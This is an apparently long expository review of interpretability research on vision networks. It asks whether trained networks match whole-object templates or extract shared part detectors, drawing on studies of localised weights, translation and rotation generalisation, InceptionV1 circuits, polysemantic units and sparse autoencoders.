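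The new network had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target. The eigenvector was positive along the stroke of the 1 and negative around it, and it was sufficient for the task. The few eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images, and they disappeared when Pearce and colleagues trained the network with stronger measures against overfitting. The researchers found the target without using any images or hints about what to look for, although they knew the answer beforehand.

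The task suits a bilinear layer unusually well because its rule accepts both very high and very low values of one weighted sum. This is equivalent to subtracting the midpoint between the two cutoffs from the sum, squaring the result, and checking whether it exceeds a threshold. One eigenvector can compute the square, and biases can supply the midpoint and threshold. Pearce and colleagues found that this network benefited greatly from biases, unlike their ordinary digit classifiers. A rule with several unrelated targets would need more eigenvectors, which might mix the targets together because the method forces the eigenvectors for each output to be perpendicular.

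The challenge and its bilinear version also tested the analysis only on networks that had learned to match a template, and it found one in each. Neither experiment shows whether the same analysis would recognise feature extraction in a network trained on a rule about shared parts. It might mistake this for template matching, because the main eigenvector of the unit that multiplies two bar responses is a picture of the whole T.

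## Training experiments that vary an object's position and orientation

The target in Casper's challenge never moved, and most of the digits in the other experiments on weights hardly did. Researchers who vary an object's pose during training usually measure whether the network recognises the object in poses that the training images left out. A few have also examined the weights, mainly in networks without convolution, where the architecture doesn't restrict a unit to a small part of the image.

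### Local detectors from images with sharp edges

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden units, each connected to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image. The images contained random blotches instead of objects, and the network had to classify each image by whether its blotches were small or large. Blotches were equally likely to appear anywhere, and the grid wrapped around at the edges, so position carried no information.

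Each image began as a smooth random pattern drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Ingrosso and Goldt then changed each pixel's value z to

x = ψ(gz) / Z

where ψ is an S-shaped function, g is a setting called the gain, and Z keeps the pixels' variance at 1. With a low gain, the function is nearly a straight line and the blotches stay blurry. With a high gain, most pixels end up near one of two values, which gives the blotches sharp edges. As a control, they generated Gaussian images in which every pair of pixels had the same correlation as in the sharp images. Both sets varied position completely, but only one had sharp edges.

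The network classified more than 98% of the sharp images correctly. About half of its hidden units developed large weights in one small region and almost none elsewhere, while the others developed wave patterns across the whole image. With the Gaussian images, accuracy was slightly lower, and every hidden unit developed waves across the whole image. Varying position is therefore not enough to make a network's hidden units local.

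Wave-shaped units suit the control images because, when position carries no information, classes of Gaussian images differ only in the strength of each spatial frequency, which these units can measure. A wave resembles no object, but anyone who measures only coverage could mistake it for a large template, because a single wave across a 28-by-28 image has a participation ratio of about 523 pixels, twice the value for random weights.

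The local units largely matched the theory's prediction for a network without convolution. They had similar patterns at different places, and with enough hidden units, these patterns covered the whole image. Their shapes closely resembled those of the filters that a convolutional network learned on the same task. The experiment provides little evidence about whether classes share detectors, because it had only two classes and no objects with parts.

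The local weights also appeared late in training. Early on, a network trained on Gaussian images did as well on sharp images as a network trained on sharp images, so both had learned only the correlations between pairs of pixels. The weights showed no sign of local detectors at that stage.

### What the pixel values have to look like

Sharp edges are one way to depart from a Gaussian distribution, and later theory worked out which departures matter. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, analysed a single ReLU unit learning the same kind of task. Early in training, the weight for pixel i changes in proportion to

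φ(aᵢ) − [(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w]ᵢ

Here aᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the unit's weighted sum, over images from the class with large blotches. Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the two classes' covariance matrices. The second term depends only on covariance and mainly limits the size of the weights, so the shape of the weights depends on the function φ.

For Gaussian pixels, φ is a straight line. For pixels that are always +1 or −1, φ starts with the same slope but curves upwards, reaching 9% above the line at a correlation of 0.5 and 28% above it at 0.8. Weights in a region that already correlates well with the unit's output therefore grow disproportionately fast, until that region dominates.

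Whether φ curves upwards depends mostly on the pixels' kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a pixel's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian pixel has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. A pixel that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that the weights would be local when the excess is negative enough and waves when it is positive enough. They checked this with several artificial data sets.

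| Excess kurtosis of each pixel | Network | Weights after training |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | One unit | Local |
| −0.93 | Ten units, output weights fixed | Local |
| −1.17 | Ten units, all weights trained | Some local, some slow waves |
| 3.28 | Ten units, output weights fixed | Slow waves |
| 3.28 | Ten units, all weights trained | Rapid waves |

For the data in the first row, the formula also predicted where the local region would form. The predicted peak matched the trained unit's peak in 26 of 28 runs with different starting weights.

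The unit can still learn waves when the pixel values are extremely non-Gaussian. Lufkin and colleagues proved this for images that are each a Gaussian pattern multiplied by a random overall contrast, under a mild condition on the two covariance tables. They confirmed it with data whose kurtosis was infinite.

This theory doesn't yet cover objects on a blank background. If the five-pixel T is equally likely to appear at every position on a five-by-five grid that wraps around, each pixel is lit a fifth of the time and has an excess kurtosis of 0.25. The theory also assumes that an image and its negative are equally likely, which isn't true of a T. Its local weights are simple bumps with no preferred orientation, unlike edge detectors, so a network would need something else to develop the bar detectors used in the small-grid examples.

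### Pruning a network trained on photographs

In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) found that training on photographs did produce detectors with a preferred orientation. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and no convolution. They trained it on almost 1.3 million photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. After training, they removed the 30% of weights closest to zero in each hidden layer, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. They repeated this many times.

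Removing 99% of the weights raised accuracy from under 9% to over 12%, which is low for ImageNet but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Pixels that remained connected to the same first-layer unit tended to be close together. The units with the most connections often had parallel bands of positive and negative weights, like edge detectors, and units with similar patterns appeared at different places in the image. Removing these units reduced accuracy much faster than removing units with few connections.

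Pellegrini and Biroli then changed the data. When they used only 2% of the photographs, pruning no longer improved accuracy, and the surviving connections were scattered as if weights had been removed at random. The same happened when they kept all the photographs but grouped the 1,000 classes into ten arbitrary sets. When they used ten meaningful groups, such as dogs or devices, the surviving connections were local again. Accuracy was above 36% for the meaningful groups and at best 13% for the arbitrary ones. The network could do little more than memorise the arbitrary groups. Local detectors therefore depend on the labels and the amount of data as well as on the images.

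Changing position had less effect. In one version, Pellegrini and Biroli shifted every photograph by a random amount each time they fed it to the network, wrapping it around at the edges. The surviving connections were still local, with stripes and patches in various orientations. The best network kept about 8% of its weights instead of 1%, so its units had more connections on average.

The theory predicts short patterns when object–position pairs outnumber hidden units. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 possible shifts, there are more than a million pairs for 1,024 first-layer units, so the result fits the prediction. But the network trained without added shifts also had local connections, so the added shifts don't explain them. Even in that network's training, pose wasn't fixed, because objects in ordinary photographs already differ in position, size and viewpoint.

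Pruning may also have changed the strategy it was meant to reveal. Ingrosso and Goldt point out that networks without convolution don't normally develop local weights when they learn to classify photographs, unless researchers prune them or add a special penalty on the weights. The pruned network, which was trained to use few connections, shows that local detectors are enough for this level of accuracy, but the original, denser network may have used something else.

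### Convolutional networks have to learn to ignore position

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested whether seven convolutional networks could recognise objects at locations where they had not seen them during training. Convolutional networks might be expected to do this because they apply built-in local filters across the whole image. Biscione and Bowers trained each network on small images placed at the middle of the left edge of a large black canvas, then tested it on the same images all over the canvas. The images came from five datasets with ten classes each, including handwritten digits, clothing and computer-generated objects. Every network reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained location.

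Networks that started from random weights mostly failed elsewhere on the canvas. Over the canvas as a whole, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than guessing. Only DenseNet-121, in which later layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones, had high accuracy on most datasets. Networks that had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs did better in every case.

VGG16 failed because the layers after its filters have separate weights for each place on the response maps. The filters respond to the object wherever it is, but training at the left edge doesn't train the weights that read the right side to recognize it. When Biscione and Bowers replaced this arrangement with global average pooling, which averages each map over all positions, VGG16 reached 98% across the canvas from random starting weights. ResNet-50 also has global average pooling but still failed, perhaps because its filters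 move in steps of more than one pixel in some layers and so miss some positions.

Networks can also learn to recognise objects regardless of position by training on other objects. Biscione and Bowers first trained four networks on images placed all over the canvas, then on a different collection placed only at the left edge. In most cases, the networks then recognised the new objects across the canvas far better than chance. However, training first on ten single pictures of objects, each placed all over the canvas, gave poor results with all the other collections, while training first on more complex collections helped with simpler ones.

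Later training can also undo what a network has learned about position. Networks that had learned the computer-generated objects everywhere fell to about 80% across the canvas after further training on the same objects at the left edge. A network's response to shifts can therefore depend on the order of its training as well as on the poses it has seen.

Whether a network recognizes an object in a new position doesn't tell us which strategy it uses. The sliding T template showed that template matching can succeed, and VGG16 could have small part detectors in its filters and still fail because of its last layers. The test is most useful for finding where in the network the dependence on position arises.

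### How position gets past pooling

A network can retain information about where an object is even after pooling over the whole feature map. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes a network that has one convolutional layer and then keeps only the largest response on each map. It learned to classify the location of a patch perfectly, although this pooling should in theory discard position.

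It did so by using the edge of the image. For example, a filter with a single weight for the pixel to its right moves every lit pixel one column to the left on the response map. A lit pixel in the leftmost column would move off the map, so the largest response is 0 for a pixel in that column and 1 for a pixel anywhere else. A deep network can use such effects far from the edge because its later units receive input from large areas.

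Networks usually add a border of zeros around the image to keep their response maps the same size, and this border gives them a fixed reference point. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that position was much harder to read from a trained VGG16's responses without the border. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, also found that a border of zeros leads networks to encode position, and that this can help or hurt their performance. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains that position information can survive global pooling because different channels, the separate response maps that a layer produces, carry information about different places.

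Finding the same filter at every position in the weights therefore doesn't show that the network uses it the same way everywhere. A part detector in the first layer could feed later units that respond to the part only near the top of the image. Checking this requires tracing the detector's connections through the later layers or measuring the effect of ablating it at different locations.

### New orientations of partly familiar objects

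Ordinary convolution doesn't supply rotated copies of a filter, so orientation is a better test than position of what a network learns from data. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify 50 individual aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of them appeared in every orientation during training. The others appeared only in a restricted set, for example turning fully about one axis but hardly at all about the other two. The researchers then tested the networks on these other aeroplanes in the orientations left out of training. They repeated the experiment with cars and with irregular figures made of blocks.

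The more objects the network had seen in every orientation, the better it recognised new orientations of objects it had seen in only some. This improvement was mainly for familiar views rotated in the plane of the image. The network also recognised objects after small rotations of any kind, and in some views with a familiar silhouette, such as an aeroplane seen from behind after training on the front. A formula based on these three kinds of similarity had a correlation above 0.8 with accuracy. In the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below the 2% expected from guessing.

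The theory of pooled templates predicts this difference between rotation in the plane and rotation in depth. Cooper and colleagues likewise suspect that the networks do poorly on rotation in depth because it hides some of the object's surfaces.

Cooper and colleagues' results are more encouraging than Perin and Deny's, whose networks saw some digits fully rotated but didn't learn to recognise other digits in orientations missing from their training images. Cooper and colleagues used at least ten fully rotated objects and much larger image sets, and either difference could explain the improvement. The results at least show that ordinary training can transfer some knowledge of rotation from one object to another, even between aeroplanes and block figures.

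Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in three convolutional designs and in a vision transformer, so it didn't depend on convolution alone. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others.

They then examined the units in the layer just before the output. For each unit and object, they compared its average response in the familiar orientations, a, with its average response in new ones, b:

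δ = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

A unit that responds at 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.86, while one that responds at 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.4. Scores were higher for the orientations in which the networks succeeded, and they rose with accuracy across experiments. The scores for restricted objects closely followed those for fully seen objects. Cooper and colleagues concluded that units learn from the fully seen objects to detect a feature in many orientations, which then helps the networks recognize other objects with the same feature.

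This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, since they didn't ablate the units to see which objects the network then recognized less well. The score includes a unit only if its average responses to both sets of orientations reach a level that only 5% of all responses exceed. A template for one orientation would respond strongly to one set and weakly to the other, so the calculation would leave it out instead of giving it a low score. A network could therefore contain many such templates and still get a high average.

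The results are better evidence that objects share units than that those units detect parts. In the theory of Anselmi and colleagues, stored views of whole objects can also make new objects recognisable after rotation.

### New combinations of object and viewpoint

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, used a grid with one row for each category and one column for each viewpoint. They withheld one combination from every row and column, then trained convolutional networks on some of the others. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint. For example, a network might see one car model only from the front and another only from the side, then have to identify the first from the side.

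One of their data sets, similar to the small-grid examples, showed nine different handwritten digits in nine positions, for 81 combinations. Others used handwritten digits in nine sizes, photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and computer-generated street scenes with five car models.

Madan and colleagues varied the number of category-viewpoint combinations in the training set but kept the number of images constant. With more combinations, there were fewer images of each, and accuracy on the familiar combinations fell somewhat, but accuracy on the withheld ones rose substantially in all four data sets. These figures combine the scores for category and viewpoint, which didn't always rise together, so they don't measure object recognition alone.

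Two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did much better than a single network with shared layers on combinations of category and viewpoint withheld from training. Doubling the width of the shared network didn't close the gap. A network that has to output an object's viewpoint must preserve information that a network that only classifies objects can discard, which may make invariant units harder to learn.

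To study individual units, Madan and colleagues combined two scores. Selectivity compares a unit's average response to its preferred category, p, with its average response to the others, q:

S = (p − q) / (p + q)

Invariance, I, is 1 minus the difference between the unit's highest and lowest responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. A category unit's specialisation score is √(S × I). In the final convolutional layer, this score rose as the networks saw more combinations, and it was higher in the separate networks. Accuracy followed the same trends.

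These scores measure how well a unit identifies an object, regardless of how it does so. Suppose a unit on the small grid responds only to a T, and equally at all nine positions. Its specialisation is 1, whether it takes the largest response among nine T templates or combines bar detectors in the right arrangement. A pooled horizontal-bar detector is an ideal part detector, but it responds equally to the T, the L and the plus, so its selectivity for category and its specialisation are both 0. Template matching and feature extraction should both produce high scores in a late layer if they work.

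### Varied poses and varied data

Changing an object's pose also creates more distinct images, so an effect that seems to come from pose might come from the extra variety alone. Madan and colleagues kept the number of images and the sets of categories and viewpoints fixed, and increased the number of viewpoints from which the network saw each category. This rules out the number of images as an explanation. But their design also uses the number of viewpoints per category as its measure of data diversity, so it can't separate the effect of pose from that of diversity. A comparison with networks that saw the same number of new backgrounds or lighting conditions, but no new viewpoints, would show whether pose in particular matters.

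Cooper and colleagues kept the restricted objects' orientations fixed, so the improvement must have come from experience with other objects. But each object had 4,000 images, so going from 10 to 40 fully seen objects also raised the number of images with unrestricted orientation from 40,000 to 160,000. The improvement could have come from a greater variety of shapes, more practice with unusual orientations, or both. Training on 10 fully seen objects with 16,000 images each would help to separate these explanations.

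Biscione and Bowers's second experiment comes closest to holding pose constant while changing the objects. All the image collections used in the first stage covered the whole canvas, but some prepared a network for new objects better than others. Seeing ten pictures in every position wasn't enough to prepare a network well. Either the variety of shapes matters in its own right, or networks that start with simple images have to change more of their weights in the second stage and lose what they learned in the first. Biscione and Bowers favoured the second explanation.

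Pose matters even less in the experiments on first-layer weights. Ingrosso and Goldt trained both networks on images in every position, but only the network trained on sharp-edged images developed local detectors. Pellegrini and Biroli found local connections with and without extra shifts, but not when they reduced the data or scrambled the meaning of the labels. Varying the pose has a clearer effect on what networks recognise than on how much of the image their first-layer units cover.

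### An experiment that would test the weights

None of these studies trains the same architecture on both fixed and varied poses and then uses the weights to determine which strategy each network has learned. Pellegrini and Biroli's experiment with shifted photographs comes closest, but it has no fixed-pose condition and measures only where the surviving connections are.

A direct test could use ten objects made of bars on the five-by-five grid. Recognising them in every orientation and position would take up to 360 templates but at most 30 bar detectors. The researcher would train networks without convolution on the objects in one pose, in four orientations, in nine positions, and in every combination of orientation and position, using hidden layers of perhaps 50, 100 and 400 units. If a shortage of units favours features, the network with 50 units should switch from templates to bar detectors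 once the objects vary in position, while the one with 400 could still store a template for every view.

The single-pose and varied-pose training sets would need the same number of distinct images. Objects shown in one pose would therefore need more variation of another kind, such as noise or missing pixels. That variation could also change the weights, as training with noise did in the bilinear networks, so some of the varied-pose networks should be trained with it too.

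For each hidden unit, the researcher would count the pixels that the raw weights cover and compare the weights with every object in every pose, with every bar, and with waves. The outgoing weights would show how many objects the unit supports. Ablating the unit would then test whether it was correctly classified as a template or a feature detector, by showing whether it matters to one object in a few similar poses or to many objects. In networks with a second hidden layer, the researcher could also check whether the connections keep the same arrangement when an object turns.

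The same measurements should first pass a blind test on networks built by hand to use templates or bars. They should also be required to leave some networks unclassified, because a network full of waves, like those trained on Gaussian images, fits neither description.

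## Reading part detectors and their wiring in large vision networks

A first-layer weight multiplies a pixel, but a weight in any later layer multiplies the response of another unit, so its size means little until we know what that unit responds to. In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, worked out what many of the units in one photograph classifier respond to and traced the weights between them. Later work on circuits in vision networks builds on theirs.

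The classifier was InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, trained on ImageNet. It has about 10,000 units, counting each filter once regardless of how many positions it covers. Its layers have names such as mixed3b and mixed4c, or 3b and 4c for short.

### Finding out what the units respond to

Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary image and gradually changes its pixels to increase a chosen unit's response. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised that response. Dataset examples are real photographs that activate the unit, so they show what it responds to in practice. Either can mislead on its own, because the optimised image may miss a second kind of pattern that also activates the unit, and photographs contain things that merely accompany the real cause. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of InceptionV1's curve detectors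 show clocks.

The slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) discuss a unit in layer 4b that responds to photographs of dogs' heads. The photographs alone can't rule out a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur that only heads have. The feature visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, so Olah concluded that the unit detects something more like a whole head.

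Once both units are identified, the weights between them become readable. In a convolutional layer, a unit's response at position p, before the activation function, is

r(p) = b + Σ W_c(q) a_c(p + q)

where the sum runs over every unit c in the layer below and every position q in the filter's window, a_c is that unit's response, and b is the bias. For any one input unit, the weights W_c(q) form a small picture, 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 in much of InceptionV1. It shows where in the window that input excites the later unit and where it inhibits it.

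Sometimes the informative connection is between units in non-adjacent layers. InceptionV1 compresses its responses into a small number of units before many of its larger filters, and these units are often hard to interpret. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) bypass them by calculating expanded weights. To do this, they multiply the weights along each route from an earlier unit to a later one and add the products, ignoring any activation functions in between. For instance, one unit in layer 3b takes its input from many detectors that separate colour from black and white. Its expanded weights show that these detectors jointly respond to a lack of colour in the centre of the window.

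Leaving out the activation functions can also hide a real connection. Suppose two ReLU units compare the inputs x and y, and a third unit adds their outputs:

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

The result is the size of the difference between x and y, so it is 3 when x is 3 and y is 0. But the two paths from x have weights of 1 and −1, which add up to an expanded weight of 0, and the same is true of y. Voss and colleagues found the same effect in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond where fine detail meets a blurry area, whichever side the detail is on. Units that detect fine detail strongly affect these detectors, but their expanded weights largely cancel.

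The evidence that a network detects parts comes from the units between the pixels and the output. Expanding the weights all the way back to the pixels wouldn't reveal which strategy the network uses, as the T on the small grid showed.

### A car from windows and wheels

The car detector in layer 4c is the best-known example of a unit that detects an object from its parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Zoom In* that it takes input from window and wheel detectors in the previous layers. The window detectors excite it at the top of its filter and the wheel detectors at the bottom. Voss and colleagues found the same arrangement by taking all the input weights at each position in the filter and generating an image that activated that combination of units. The resulting grid shows window features above wheel features.

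The layout matters because a unit could also use windows and wheels wherever they appear. The table compares three made-up filters, each with two positions, top and bottom. Every part detector outputs 1 where its part is present, and every weight is 1, 0 or −1.

| What the filter's window contains | Weights of 1 everywhere | Windows at top, wheels at bottom | The same, with −1 for each part in the wrong place |
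|---|---|---|---|
| Windows above wheels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheels above windows | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Both parts in both places | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The first filter is a plain feature list, and it responds most strongly to the jumble. The second rejects an upside-down car but gives the jumble the same score as a car. Only the third, which has inhibition, scores the car above both. The car detector in InceptionV1 therefore isn't a plain feature list. It works more like a structural description with one relation, "above", stored in the positions of its weights.

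A whole-car template in the same layer would also take its input from earlier units, because no unit that deep receives pixels directly. Its strongest weights would connect it to general detectors for lines, curves and textures. Those inputs would trace one car from one viewpoint if drawn at their positions in the filter, with horizontal lines along the roof and curves around the wheel arches. None of the earlier units would be a wheel detector. A van, or the same car seen from the front, would match the template poorly and might need its own template.

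The window and wheel detectors thus meet two of the four criteria for feature extraction, because several detectors work together and each covers only part of the object. The car detector's input weights can't show whether other classes share the wheel detector. Evidence of sharing would have to come from the wheel detector's outgoing weights, or from ablating it and finding that recognition of bicycles got worse as well as recognition of cars. This interpretation also depends on the labels "window" and "wheel", which have been tested much less than the label "curve".

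### Dog heads that face left or right

InceptionV1's circuit for dogs' heads falls between template matching and feature extraction. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many units that detect dog features. Olah and colleagues traced the circuit across four layers. In the first three, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Units in the fourth layer take input from both and respond to a head facing either way.

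Within each pathway, the network combines parts in a specific arrangement. For example, the units that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. Where the pathways merge, the weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in opposite directions from the centre of the filter, so the snout ends up in the same place for both.

The network stores a separate case for each direction of the head and then accepts either one, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". This surprised them, because a unit could more simply have ignored direction by accepting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. In theory, storing one pattern per orientation takes a lot of capacity when there are many orientations, but here there are only two, and each pattern is built from parts.

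Because the pathways inhibit each other, a simplified version of the circuit computes the same sum of two ReLUs as the boundary detector, with x as the evidence for a left-facing head and y as the evidence for a right-facing one. The response is strong when only one kind of evidence is strong and zero when the two are equal. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They add that signals from parts of heads also reach the later detectors by more direct routes.

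Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, which supports the division by direction. The detector seems to depend on pose, as a template does, but it also seems to be a feature the network shares across several kinds of animal.

### Ten copies of a curve detector

Layer 3b contains ten units that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover almost the full circle. The network had to learn these units from its training images because convolution doesn't supply rotated copies. *Zoom In* uses them as its main example of equivariance in the weights.

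The curve detectors in 3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in 3a. The 5-by-5 grid of weights from a simple curve detector to a later one with the same orientation is itself shaped like a curve, with positive weights along the arc and small negative or zero weights around it. The later unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve appear at every point along the arc, each pointing in the right direction. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same arc.

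If one compares two curve detectors 90 degrees apart, the weights have the same pattern, rotated by 90 degrees. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a and b are an earlier and a later unit at particular positions, and T rotates both units and their positions by the same angle. In other words, the weight between two units depends on their relative orientation and position. Convolution enforces the same rule for shifts. For rotation, nothing in InceptionV1's design requires it, and the network follows it only approximately.

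Other circuits remove the dependence on orientation. A circle contains curves at every angle, so a circle detector can take input from all the curve detectors, each at the matching position around a ring. The circle detector then responds equally when the image is rotated. Olah and colleagues found this arrangement at several sizes, with small circles in early layers and larger ones in later layers.

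The theory of varied orientation predicted this pattern for networks that extract features, and InceptionV1's early layers fit it well. Its middle layers fit it less well because rotated copies are less common there and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing snouts, are more common. This may be because photographs contain curves at all angles but mostly show animals upright. The middle layers also have separate dog-head detectors for short and long snouts, so the network stores separate cases for differences in shape as well as pose.

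Olah and colleagues tested the idea by training a new network whose design forced half of its units to have 16 rotated copies. They did not tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. It still learned counterparts of the detector families they had already found in InceptionV1, including those for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. Because the InceptionV1 findings came first, this counts as a successful prediction.

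### Testing whether a unit detects curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough tests of any single detector. The researchers drew curves with different orientations and radii and measured each unit's response. The best of these drawings activated a curve detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner. When they rotated photographs that activated one unit, its response weakened and the next unit in the family responded more strongly.

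One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. He labelled them as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or images with no relevant curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But strong activations are rare, and weak responses to other things are much more common. To account for this, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by its frequency. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output.

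Cammarata and colleagues attribute this large remainder to noise and labelling errors, because tracing which inputs had caused a response revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. This is reasonable, though the people who looked for those curves already believed that the unit detected them. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the units are less stable than the name "curve detector" suggests.

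Outside OpenAI, *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* took a similar approach. It presented units in an image classifier with 362 artificial shapes used in earlier recordings of brain cells, and found shape tuning like that in V4, an area of the visual cortex.

The strongest test of a proposed circuit is to rebuild it. Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending with curve detectors, without any training. The program relied only on the researchers' account of how the natural circuit works. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that these artificial units respond much like InceptionV1's own across a range of orientations and radii. The reconstruction shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but it can't show that the natural units use nothing else. *Zoom In* notes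 many smaller weights whose role the researchers didn't understand.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units don't have one clear meaning. A unit in layer 4e responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its feature visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a subtle property that all three share. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and regard them as a major obstacle. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

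The car detector leads directly to this problem. In 4c, the network has one unit that responds to cars. In the next layer, the response to cars is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. A simple version shows how it could work. Suppose two units respond to different breeds of dog, which never appear in the same place, and a car activates both at 0.7. A later unit can find cars with

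ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

which is 0 for either breed and 0.4 for a car. If both breeds did appear together, the result would be 1, and the network would report a car that wasn't there.

Polysemantic units also undermine an earlier test for templates, which counts how many classes a unit supports. The test worked for dense associative memory, but it would count the unit in 4e as a shared feature even though cats' faces and cars have no part in common. Ablating the unit could damage the recognition of both, which would wrongly appear to confirm that the feature is shared. Measures of a unit's selectivity can also disagree. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several of them on units in AlexNet, another photograph classifier. The estimates differed so much that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about when networks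 learn detectors for whole objects.

The main reply is to stop treating single units as the basic elements. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of responses x in a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature direction, a fixed pattern of responses across units, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. There are usually more features than units, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one input. If the response to cars is spread over several dog units, a single feature direction can represent it.

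*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to InceptionV1's early layers. The ten curve detectors in layer 3b left gaps at some orientations, and the autoencoder found more curve features that filled several of them. It also split a unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton trained more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an imperfection of the method.

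Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the trend systematically. In layers 3a and 3b, she initially trained the autoencoder on only one branch, a group of filters of one size, because she expected each feature to stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports more examples of features spread across layers and concludes that an overall view of the network is still missing.

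A sparse autoencoder that penalises total feature strength is biased towards merging parts that regularly occur together into one feature for the whole object. Suppose a layer represents a horizontal bar and a vertical bar by two perpendicular directions of length 1. A T activates both at strength 1, so describing it with two bar features takes a total strength of 2. A single T feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, can describe the same response with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. A whole-object feature in the autoencoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network stores a template. The same penalty favours separate features for the double-curve unit's two curves if they rarely occur together.

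### Object parts in vision transformers

Most of the early circuits came from convolutional networks, where a filter's small window encourages local detectors. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for similar features in three vision transformers: one trained on labelled photographs, one trained without labels (DINOv2), and one trained on captioned pictures (CLIP). They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than individual units. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret.

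Early layers contained mostly colours, lines and other simple patterns, while object parts and whole objects became more common with depth. One feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many different animals, as a shared part detector should. A corner detector in the first layer was much more rigid, responding to an L-shaped corner only when it lined up with the transformer's grid of patches and failing when it fell across several patches. Within a patch, the detector therefore had the same weakness as a fixed template, although it matched only part of an object.

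The transformers also contained curve detectors that together covered every angle, and features that responded to particular rows, columns or places in the image. In one case, Kim and colleagues traced a detector for the upper half of a curve back through simpler curves and lines to contrasts in colour. InceptionV1, a convolutional network, builds its curve detectors in much the same order, so this sequence doesn't depend on convolution.

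To find such circuits, they estimated how much each feature in one layer affected the important features in the next, and kept the strongest. This differs from reading weights, because the estimates come from the network's response to a particular image. They then measured how much of the full network's preference for the correct class a circuit could reproduce on its own:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full network) − m(empty))

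Here m is the score of the correct class minus the average score of all classes, and the empty circuit has none of the features. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness for the transformer trained on labels was 94% with features and 61% with individual units. Randomly chosen features reached 30%.

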